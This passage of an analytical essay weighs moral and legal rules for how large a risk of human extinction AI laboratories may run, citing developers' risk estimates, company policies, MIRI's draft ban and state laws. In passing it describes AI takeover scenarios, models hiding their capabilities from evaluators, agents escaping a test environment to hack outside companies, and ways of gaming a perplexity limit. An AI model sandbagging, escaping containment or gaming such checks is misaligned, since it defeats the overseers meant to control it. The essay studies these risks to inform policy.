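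Others argue that a democracy must respect the refusal whether or not it is correct. A vote counts the same whatever the voter's reasons, so people who would never accept the risk may vote against it, and politicians should not dismiss their answers as errors. But treating their refusal as absolute would give them a veto, which is much stronger than a vote. Baron and Leshner point out that if one person gives a forest infinite value, the average value becomes infinite, whatever everyone else thinks. If another person gives infinite value to something that conflicts with the forest, no decision is possible. Refusing any risk of extinction could conflict in the same way with a parent's equally absolute belief that nobody may withhold a cure from a dying child.

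In *Value Analysis of Political Behavior*, Baron argues that protected values often work as "moralistic" goals, which people try to impose on others regardless of the others' true interests. This is a fair worry about someone who wants to ban a private choice. It applies less well to the laboratory, because the objectors would also die if the project failed, so they are defending themselves as well as imposing a principle. But a defender of the veto still has to explain why the objectors' refusal should override the wishes of patients who want a cure, even when *p* is one in a billion.

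Sceptics reply that the refusal is insincere. People say that nothing could justify risking humanity, yet they pay taxes for nuclear weapons and vote for governments that allow research on dangerous viruses. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that what a community declares sacred may differ from what its members choose.

The charge that these people are posing is weak, though. Baron and Spranca found the usual signs of protected values even when the experimenters could not tell which values people were answering about, so a wish to impress cannot fully explain them. Baron and Leshner add that people who break their own rules may feel guilty when they notice, which suggests that they meant what they said. To show that people's choices contradict their refusal, a sceptic would need cases in which they knowingly imposed a comparable risk of extinction for an ordinary benefit. Driving to work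 is not such a case, because hardly anyone thinks it might end humanity. Paying taxes that fund nuclear weapons is not a clear case either, because most taxpayers never chose to have the weapons, and many who support them believe that they make war less likely.

The more plausible criticism is that people have stated a rule more broadly than they would on reflection. If so, the weight of a refusal should depend on *p*. Even when the benefit was guaranteed, people with protected values approved a one-in-ten risk of much smaller harms in only 8% of cases, so a judge can safely assume that they mean what they say about a one-in-ten risk of extinction. Most would probably still refuse at one in ten thousand. At one in a billion, a judge should ask them rather than presume either answer, and should tell them what the laboratory offers in return. They may well refuse if it offers only wealth, but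 people who want above all to protect human survival have a reason to say yes if the laboratory can show that its system would lower humanity's total risk of extinction.

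## Judging AI development at the probabilities its leaders cite

Several people who build frontier AI, or oversee those who do, estimate the danger at close to one in ten. Their figures cover different outcomes and periods, so none of them is a direct estimate of *p*.

### What the figures refer to

Hubinger's figure is clearly about extinction. In a post on 8 September 2026, he wrote that people at Anthropic "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and he put the chance above 10% within the next decade (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). He added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which means making it reliably do what people intend. Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (2026) reports that Hubinger considers current risks low and that his 10% is for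 a future without proper safeguards.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10–20%, and that Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, has put it as high as 20%. Hinton gave his estimate for the next thirty years on BBC radio in December 2024. Musk said in March 2024 that he probably agreed with Hinton, but didn't give a time frame.

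Amodei's figures cover more than extinction. In 2023 he put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%. Asked for his P(doom) in a September 2025 interview, he gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* adds that he gave the other 75% to things going "really, really well". That leaves no room for a middling future, so he was probably speaking loosely.

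Altman's recent warnings describe the direction of AI development without giving percentages. Axios reports that shortly before Hubinger's post, Altman and other OpenAI leaders said AI was speeding into a frightening phase that people might not control. In 2023, Altman, Hinton and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, has given the most detailed figures. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company. In a footnote to *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" at 4% over one year and 15% over three. He described these numbers as subjective beliefs, not the output of a precise or stable model.

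Two months later Christiano sounded more worried. In a lecture in Toronto on 10 November, he said an AI takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if developers took the fastest and easiest path, according to Wilkins's *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* (2026). Wilkins takes the estimate to cover the next year or so, but EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) gives the period as three years. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), published on 16 November, he put the risk of takeover in the next year closer to 10% than to 1%.

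Researchers outside the companies' leadership are less alarmed on the whole. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 5%. The mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high answers. AI Impacts asked other participants only about cases where humans fail to control AI, and their median was 10%. A narrower outcome can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so the wording of the question influenced the answers.

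| Who and when | Figure | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2023 | 10–25% | catastrophe on the scale of civilisation | none given |
| AI researchers, late 2023 | median 5%, mean 16.2% | extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power | none given |
| Musk, March 2024 | 10–20% | AI ends humanity | none given |
| Hinton, December 2024 | 10–20% | human extinction | thirty years |
| Amodei, September 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none given |
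| Hubinger, September 2026 | above 10% | AI kills all humans | ten years |
| Christiano, September 2026 | 4% and 15% | catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | one year and three years |
| Christiano, 10 November 2026 | about 50% | AI takeover, if developers take the fastest path | three years |
| Christiano, 10 November 2026 | perhaps 20% | people are dead, enslaved or unable to live normally | one year |
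| Christiano, 16 November 2026 | about 10% | AI takeover | one year |

A takeover might leave most people alive. In 2023 Christiano gave a 10–20% chance of a takeover in which many or most humans die, but up to a 50% chance of "doom" soon after AI reaches human level (Fortune, 2023). He seems to have counted as doom many futures in which most people survive. In his September statement he wrote that if people lost control of superintelligence, "most people could die", which is still short of extinction. A 10% chance of takeover would mean about a 3% chance of extinction if one takeover in three killed everyone, and a 1% chance if one in ten did.

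### From the whole field to one laboratory

Hubinger's 10% is for the whole field. If five companies contribute to it equally and independently, each adds about 2.1% over the decade. If each company releases four models a year, the average risk per release is about one in 1,900, which is far below 10% but still more than five times one in ten thousand.

The risk probably isn't spread so evenly. If current models are fairly safe, as Hubinger thinks, most of it may come from the few projects that first produce superintelligence. Christiano expects people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it without better alignment than they have now. He told Patel that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping it under control. So for a project that aimed at superintelligence with today's methods, one in ten would be a low estimate of the chance of losing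 control, and not an unreasonable estimate of *p*.

A company's effect on the total risk can also differ from its share of that risk, depending on how its rivals respond. So a person can accept Hubinger's figure for the field without knowing whether a particular company raises or lowers the risk.

### Verdicts at three levels of risk

The table applies the main views to the laboratory in the running example, where *p* is the risk from its own project. "Yes" means the laboratory may build if the assumption in the last column holds, and "no" means it may not.

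| View | One in a billion | One in ten thousand | One in ten | Assumption behind the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction is infinitely bad (Schell) | no | no | no | refusing to build carries no risk of extinction |
| Nobody may stake humanity's existence (Jonas) | no | no | no | there is serious evidence that the system could kill everyone |
| Radioactive waste standard, scaled up (Kent) | no | no | no | the limit must shrink in proportion to the number of deaths |
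| Limit based on reactor safety (Russell) | yes | no | no | the public's tolerance for meltdowns is a fair guide |
| Future people count as much as present people | yes | no | no | 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake, and success would not improve them |
| Right against unfair risk (Hansson) | yes | perhaps | no | everyone at risk shares in the benefits, and healthy children can wait for a safer system |
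| Survival comes first | yes | yes | no | success removes nearly all the danger from nuclear war and engineered diseases, about 1.5% by 2100 |
| Limit of 2% (Aaronson) | yes | yes | no | the limit covers a single bargain |
| Wealth against extinction, with γ = 2 | yes | yes | no | success brings 30% growth forever, shared by everyone |
| Only present people count (Bostrom) | yes | yes | yes | success adds 1,360 years to each life, and the only alternative is never to build |
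| Lesser of two dangers | yes | yes | yes | a rival would otherwise launch a more dangerous system, and building first prevents it |

The doctrine of double effect has no row because it leaves the size of a proportionate risk open.

Nine of the eleven views rule out a one-in-ten risk, for very different reasons. Someone who rejects Schell's infinities and Jonas's metaphysics still has to answer the arguments from engineering standards, the interests of children and the value of future generations. A one-in-ten risk would be acceptable under the growth model if γ were 1 instead of 2.

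The two views that permit a one-in-ten risk also do so only under narrow conditions. Bostrom's result compares launching now with never launching. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical capabilities, could "greatly reduce" the risk of something going seriously wrong. If that work halved a one-in-ten risk, a two-year wait would be worthwhile even in Bostrom's model, and a wait of about seven years would be worthwhile at the actual death rate. Someone who counts only people now alive and agrees with Amodei about the value of extra time should therefore oppose launching today at a one-in-ten risk.

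The argument from rivals, likewise, gives no support to a company that could get its rivals to wait.

At a risk of one in ten thousand, people disagree mainly about how much future people count and whether a technology that could end civilisation should meet a stricter standard than a nuclear reactor. Only Schell, Jonas and the scaled-up waste standard rule out a risk of one in a billion.

The verdict on real companies also depends on whether one judges each release or the whole company. If Hubinger's 10% is divided equally among the companies, each company's share is 2.1%, slightly over Aaronson's limit, but the risk from each of its forty releases is far below it. Someone who judged releases one at a time would therefore approve all of them, even though the decade's total risk is unacceptable on almost every view in the table.

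### Why the companies go ahead

Amodei has given the fullest defence of building AI despite the danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He argued that refusing to build would deprive humanity of these benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers, and that building too fast would be reckless. He therefore wants companies to slow down without stopping.

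Amodei also believes that Anthropic makes its competitors safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls this the "Race to the Top", and denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then take more interest in the practice.

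There is some evidence that this works. Amodei's September essay committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Within hours, Altman promised OpenAI would do the same, according to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026). But these promises are modest compared with the danger Amodei describes, and he concedes that a company at the front also speeds up the whole field.

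Suppose the other companies would run a 20% risk of causing extinction without Anthropic, and Anthropic adds an independent 2% risk of its own. Anthropic's presence then lowers the total only if its example brings the others' risk below about 18.4%. That is a small reduction, so the argument could well be right. But if competition from Anthropic instead raised the others' risk to 22%, the total would be about 23.6%. Nobody outside the companies can easily tell which has happened.

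Amodei objects to comparing AI development with throwing "grim cosmic dice" that have a fixed chance of disaster. He says developers can make the risk very small, though never zero, by choosing well. He is right that *p* depends on what people do, but an estimate of *p* should already include the chance that they choose badly. A driver who could make a journey safe by slowing down still runs a large risk if he is likely to speed.

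He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. This is a weak condition, because something can be possible and still unlikely. An executive could think that safe AI is possible, put the chance of disaster at 25%, and never have to stop. To protect people, the condition would have to depend on how likely success is when the decision is made.

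Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. Christiano disagrees. He favours a temporary halt to work on better training algorithms, because poor security at the companies leaves the results open to theft. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports Christiano's view that fixing this could take six to twelve months, and that a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to it. If he is right about security, a careful company that races ahead may let the governments it wants to beat steal its methods. He admits that few people share his view.

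### Resignations and public criticism

By June 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) had counted at least ten people who had quit the biggest AI companies over grave concerns about the technology. Jacob Coxon's resignation, which drew Hubinger's reply, attracted far more attention. Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote on 8 September 2026 that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives".

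Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. That timing makes it hard to dismiss his warning as an attempt to raise the company's value. His departure is weaker evidence about the motives of colleagues who stayed, some of whom may profit if investors think the technology is powerful enough to be dangerous. After months of conversations with dozens of people at these companies, Axios found them increasingly frightened.

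A reporter for Fortune (2026) complained that posts like Coxon's leave the public anxious and unsure what to do. But according to CTech's *Gambling with our lives*, Coxon did suggest that preventing a global race may eventually require a temporary ban on making models more capable. In a television discussion on TPT, a journalist who had followed the story said Coxon had concluded that no private company, Anthropic or any other, could develop AI safely while competing with other companies and with China, so governments would have to act.

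Many people still at the companies want something similar. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development (Fortune, 2026). They agree with Coxon about much of the danger, but not about whether to keep working in the meantime.

In October 2026 the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio sided with those who leave, in an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. The obvious objection is that if cautious people leave, less cautious people will make the decisions. Someone like Hubinger, who works on making AI safe, may lower the risk by staying. But safety staff also make a company more attractive to recruits, customers and governments, which may help it grow faster. Amodei's account of recruitment gives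 Bengio some support, because if companies copy whatever attracts talented people, they should also respond when talented people refuse to work for them.

In November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed it by 24 November. The signers object that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite Anthropic's February 2026 decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. Anthropic could answer that stopping alone would only let others take the lead, which may be a good reason not to pause alone but doesn't make the company safe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, observes that a company can be the best available option and still fall short of what the situation requires.

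### Whether it is inconsistent to believe the figure and build

Critics often accuse these developers of contradicting themselves. Wilkins asks why people who think their company's products could wipe out humanity don't spend every waking hour tearing the wires out of the walls. The writer Cal Newport goes further in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*, treating the estimates as a threat.

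A developer who puts the risk at 10% and keeps building is inconsistent only if they also believe that nobody may run such a risk for these benefits or in these circumstances. Someone who shares Bostrom's assumptions can reject that belief because the benefits are so large, and Amodei can reject it because he thinks Anthropic reduces the total risk. Both positions may still be wrong about facts or values.

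Christiano's position is harder to judge. He thinks the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, yet he sits on the board of the foundation that oversees OpenAI. He says he joined to support safety oversight, because OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it did what the situation requires. His view and his role are consistent, as they would be for a reformer who joined the board of a dangerous chemical plant. They would stop being consistent if he went along with the board in approving risks he considered unacceptable.

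Developers' actions can show whether their defence is sincere. Those who cite their rivals should support a verified agreement to stop and be willing to say beforehand what evidence would make them stop. Amodei partly meets this standard, since he has called for coordination between companies and with China. Anthropic's decision to drop its commitments to pause counts against the company, because it gives outsiders less reason to believe that Anthropic would ever stop.

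Consistency is also a low standard. A developer who openly accepts a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone because he values extra wealth very highly is consistent, but he is far more dangerous than a hypocrite who talks carelessly about doom while building harmless software. Hypocrisy matters mostly as evidence that people don't believe the figures they cite, which is a reason to give those figures less weight.

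### If the figures are far too high

Some people reject the estimates. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has put the chance of such a disaster below 0.01%. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median expert gave it 3%.

These sceptics have reasonable grounds for doubt. People who already fear AI are more likely to take jobs in AI safety, so the opinions of people in those jobs are a biased sample. Axios takes the insiders seriously but calls their vague warnings "impossible to validate or appraise". Christiano's estimate for the next year rose from 4% to about 10% in ten weeks. He may have been right to raise it, since one reason he gave was that AI systems had produced hundreds of new mathematical results. But an estimate that changes this quickly is a poor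 basis for fine distinctions.

A sceptic who thinks an AI laboratory has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of causing human extinction may support its work without approving of a one-in-ten chance. Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton could hold the same moral view and still give opposite advice, because they disagree about how likely extinction is. Supporting AI development therefore doesn't show that someone would accept a high risk of extinction.

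But sceptics, like safety analysts, have to allow for the chance that they are wrong. Suppose a sceptic thinks *p* is one in ten thousand but gives a 10% chance to the view that it is one in ten. Their overall estimate should then be about 1%, a hundred times the original figure. To keep it as low as two in ten thousand, they would have to be 99.9% sure that the pessimists are wrong. Few people could justify that much confidence about a technology that its developers do not understand well.

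A developer who believes the risk of extinction is 10% cannot excuse building the system by citing a sceptic's estimate of one in ten thousand. If the evidence really supports the lower estimate, building the system may be permissible. But the developer has still shown a willingness to run a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, much like someone who fires a gun at a crowd believing it is loaded when it is empty.

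## Turning each view into rules for frontier AI

Developers and sceptics may never agree on *p*, so governments have to decide what laboratories are allowed to do while that disagreement lasts. The absolutist, threshold and weighing views each imply a different rule, and each rule roughly matches a real proposal.

### A ban on building superintelligence

An absolutist would want a permanent ban on any system that could credibly cause human extinction, perhaps with an exception for systems that lower the total risk. The nearest real proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft released in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk. It builds on Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book, in which they argue that if anyone built superintelligence with methods and knowledge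 remotely like today's, everyone would die.

None of these writers forbids every risk. Yudkowsky and Soares think *p* is close to one, which would rule out the laboratory's project on almost any view. The MIRI researchers think even a one-in-ten chance of extinction is unacceptable, because the nuclear industry and others take strict precautions against dangers hundreds of times less likely and millions of times less deadly. That is a good argument for a low limit, but not for forbidding a one-in-a-billion risk.

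They also expect the ban to end once developers can build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. Tens of thousands of people signed a similar statement in late 2025. It asked for a prohibition until there was "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Neither condition includes a probability, so the people who lift the ban will still have to choose a limit on *p*. The ban would never end if scientists called only a zero risk safe, but it might end if they accepted a risk of one in ten thousand.

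Until then, nobody would need to estimate *p*, because the draft limits computing power. It prohibits training that takes more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and requires approval and monitoring above 10²². The upper limit is strict, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times that many operations. The laboratory could not exceed this limit even if *p* were one in a billion. But if the laboratory found a way to train a lethal system with fewer than 10²² operations, the computing limits alone would not prevent the training.

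The draft therefore also restricts research on better training methods and bans anyone from keeping more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second each, they would reach the lower limit in about a week and the upper one in two years. Both limits would weaken as training methods improved. If researchers cut the computing needed for a given ability by two thirds each year, then after four years 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes about 8 × 10²⁵ now.

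Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Counting chips avoids part of this problem, because only a few companies can make them. Ideas are much harder to track, and the draft relies on interviews and whistleblowers to find forbidden research.

The MIRI researchers concede that their agreement would give up some benefits of AI and create some openings for authoritarian rule, though they think the present course creates more. Under it, countries would start with sanctions and export controls, but might have to disrupt a project that refused to stop. Yudkowsky wrote in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023) that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike and to accept some risk of nuclear war.

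Suppose enforcing the ban added a 10% chance of nuclear war, and one such war in a thousand caused extinction. Enforcement would then add a one-in-ten-thousand risk of extinction. That would be well worth accepting to remove a one-in-ten risk from the laboratory, but absurd to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. The comparison is much closer for someone who counts deaths. A 10% chance of a nuclear war that killed five billion people would mean 500 million expected deaths, against 800 million from a one-in-ten chance of extinction. A ban that the United States and China both want is therefore far better than one they would have to impose by force. An absolutist who refuses to add any risk of extinction could not support enforcement by force.

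A ban in one country would achieve little. The MIRI researchers estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They admit that governments do not yet have the political will for an agreement.

Some opponents of frontier AI have gone to court instead. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco under California's laws against unfair business practices, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, and they cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

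California courts have sometimes tested for unfairness by weighing the harm a practice causes against its usefulness, so a judge might have to do the weighing that an absolutist rejects. The leaders' warnings are also hard to use as evidence, since none of their figures is an estimate of *p* for one company's project. And if such statements can be used to shut a company down, executives have a reason to stop making them.

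### A limit on *p*, with the burden of proof on the developer

Under a threshold rule, a regulator would set a limit and the laboratory would have to show that *p* was below it. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) think that regulators are the right people to set such limits, but that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to decide individual cases. They advise companies to choose a limit on risk, use it to work out which capabilities would be too dangerous, and base decisions mainly on tests for those capabilities.

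The best-known company frameworks adopted the tests but not the number. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require to keep catastrophic risk "at an acceptable level". Häggström describes OpenAI's first framework, which covered cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the ability to act autonomously. OpenAI graded a model from low to critical in each area and took the highest grade as the model's overall risk.

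Capability triggers are practical because a company can test whether a model can break into a computer, but has no test for the chance that the model ends humanity. That chance depends on more than capability, though. Suppose the laboratory's system could take over the world if it tried and nobody stopped it. Then *p* is roughly the chance that it tries, times the chance that the safeguards fail, times the chance that everyone dies as a result. If each is 10%, *p* is one in a thousand. If they are 50%, 50% and 40%, *p* is one in ten. The capability test gives the same result in both cases, so the company still has to decide whether its safeguards are good enough, and there is no agreed standard for deciding that.

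Häggström doubts the tests too. No finite number of them can cover every situation a model will meet, and people kept discovering new abilities in earlier models months after release. A model clever enough to deceive its testers could pretend to be weaker than it is, so the results are reliable only if the model is already trustworthy. In 2023, OpenAI concluded from its tests that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of spreading and gathering resources by itself, and it released the model while calling for further research.

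Even honest testing cannot establish that a probability is very small. If a system passes *n* independent tests without failing, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The laboratory would need 30,000 passes to support a limit of one in ten thousand, and three billion to support one in a billion. Every test would also have to be as realistic and tempting as the situations the system will face after release.

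A laboratory that cannot measure *p* can still try to argue that *p* is small. A safety case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four ways to make one for AI. Developers can argue that the system cannot cause a catastrophe, that their controls would stop it from causing one, that it would not cause one even though it could, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now uses safety cases, with reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release.

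The laboratory could support a limit of one in ten thousand with two independent arguments if it were 99% sure of each. For a limit of one in a billion, it would have to be about 99.997% sure of each. A safety case also needs a critical reader, because a laboratory that judges its own case is in effect choosing its own limit. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) argue that a promise to write a viable safety case is easier to game than a limit on a concrete measurement.

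A threshold rule with this burden of proof forbids the laboratory to build the system unless it can show that *p* is below the limit. If the system would have prevented half of the world's 62 million yearly deaths, a year's delay would result in 31 million more deaths, about the number expected from a 0.4% chance of killing eight billion people. Someone who counts only people now alive should therefore accept the delay if work during that year could lower *p* from 10% to 9%. But if *p* was one in ten thousand from the start, the delay would result in about forty times as many deaths as the expected number from launching.

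American law does not set a limit on *p*. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the upper limit in MIRI's draft. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion of damage, in one incident. Developers must report serious incidents within 15 days, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They choose their own thresholds, however, so a developer whose framework openly accepted a one-in-ten risk of extinction could apparently comply.

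New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same revenue threshold and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that must publish a framework. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 barred developers from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Lawmakers dropped that ban when they rewrote the act to follow California's law.

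Neither law sets a numerical limit because both drew on the companies' frameworks, as GovAI notes. OpenAI has proposed turning both laws, along with Illinois's SB 315, into federal rules, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The Illinois law will require annual independent audits from 2028. That is an improvement, but an auditor who thinks *p* is one in ten will still have no legal limit to compare it with.

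### Slowing down on agreed conditions

Someone who weighs risks against benefits wants a laboratory to slow down when extra time would reduce the danger enough to outweigh the losses from delay. Supporters call this pacing. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) distinguishes it from a pause, because pacing means choosing how fast AI develops, so that governments can let developers speed up when security is good and make them slow down when institutions cannot cope. Leicht supports preparing for it but complains that nobody knows how it would work.

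Under its original policy, Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026, explaining that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead contains recommendations for the whole industry, regular risk reports, external review and some commitments related to competitors.

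Anthropic thereby moved from a threshold rule towards weighing. It could instead have made its promise conditional, naming certain rivals and committing to match their restraint if that restraint was verified.

OpenAI has shown that a company can pause alone, at least briefly. In July 2026 it revealed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the company paused training and testing of its most capable models again in September, "at a real competitive cost". Pauses of days or weeks are weak evidence that a company would stop for a year.

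On 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gives keeping people in control as the reason both to continue building AI and to limit it. Laboratories would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do. But Constantin notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

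Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a fair complaint about the present text, but the weighing view does recommend limits that change with the evidence. A larger gap is that Altman and Brockman don't say what chance of losing control would be too high. They write that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control, but nobody proposes to surrender control for certain, so the promise means little without that threshold.

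OpenAI prefers to set the limits using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. Researchers have the model predict each next word, or piece of a word, and record the probability it gave to the one that actually came next. The loss is the average of −ln(probability), and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among ten equally likely words. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers agree not to go below a given score until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

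Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but found drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss measures only the first stage of training and misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit on loss alone would give laboratories a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, and they could spend the waiting time finding better training methods.

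Larsen and colleagues add that companies could cheat. A model that never uses the letter Z may be extremely capable, but it gives zero probability to every word containing that letter, so its perplexity is infinite and it would pass any limit. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones. They also worry that companies would store up better methods during the delay and use them all at once if someone lifted or broke the limit. They still favour the proposal, provided a reasonable third party enforces it, because it would slow development and could be improved later.

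Perplexity is an even less direct measure of *p* than a capability test. The figures in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* look more useful to a judge deciding how long the laboratory should wait. They cover how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its actions, and how the company divides its computing power. None of them gives *p*, but together they could help an outsider assess whether safety work is keeping up, and therefore whether waiting is lowering *p* quickly enough to be worthwhile.

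### The laboratory under each set of rules

The table shows what would happen to the laboratory under each regime, including when nobody can put a convincing upper bound on *p*.

| Rules | Who must show what | Main evidence | If nobody can bound *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft ban | the laboratory, that it stays within the computing and research limits | chip records, inspections, interviews | it may not build superintelligence |
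| Limit on *p* | the laboratory, that *p* is below the limit | a safety case that an independent body accepts | it may not build |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | the laboratory, that it has published a framework and follows it | its own documents and incident reports | it may build |
| Anthropic's 2026 policy | the company, that it has assessed the risks | risk reports and external review | the company decides |
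| OpenAI's shared limits | the laboratory, that its safeguards are sufficient for the next step | perplexity scores and evidence that people can monitor its models | nobody has decided |
| The November lawsuit | the laboratory's opponents, that its conduct is unfair | company leaders' warnings | it may build unless the court stops it |

The last column matters more to developers than the choice between one in a million and one in a billion, because none of them can yet prove either figure. Stopping every project with an unknown *p* would block some harmless ones, but permitting them all would allow a system with a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, as American law now does. Regulators could limit both mistakes by placing the full burden of proof only on projects that aim at superintelligence or would let AI systems improve themselves without human oversight, and applying lighter rules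 to ordinary models.

Before agreeing on any limit, governments could take the smaller step of requiring each developer to publish its estimate of *p* for a planned system, the argument behind it, and the value of *p* at which it would stop. SB 53 already penalises materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If every company had to give a figure, executives could no longer protect themselves from lawsuits by keeping quiet, and regulators would at least know which companies think the risk is one in ten.
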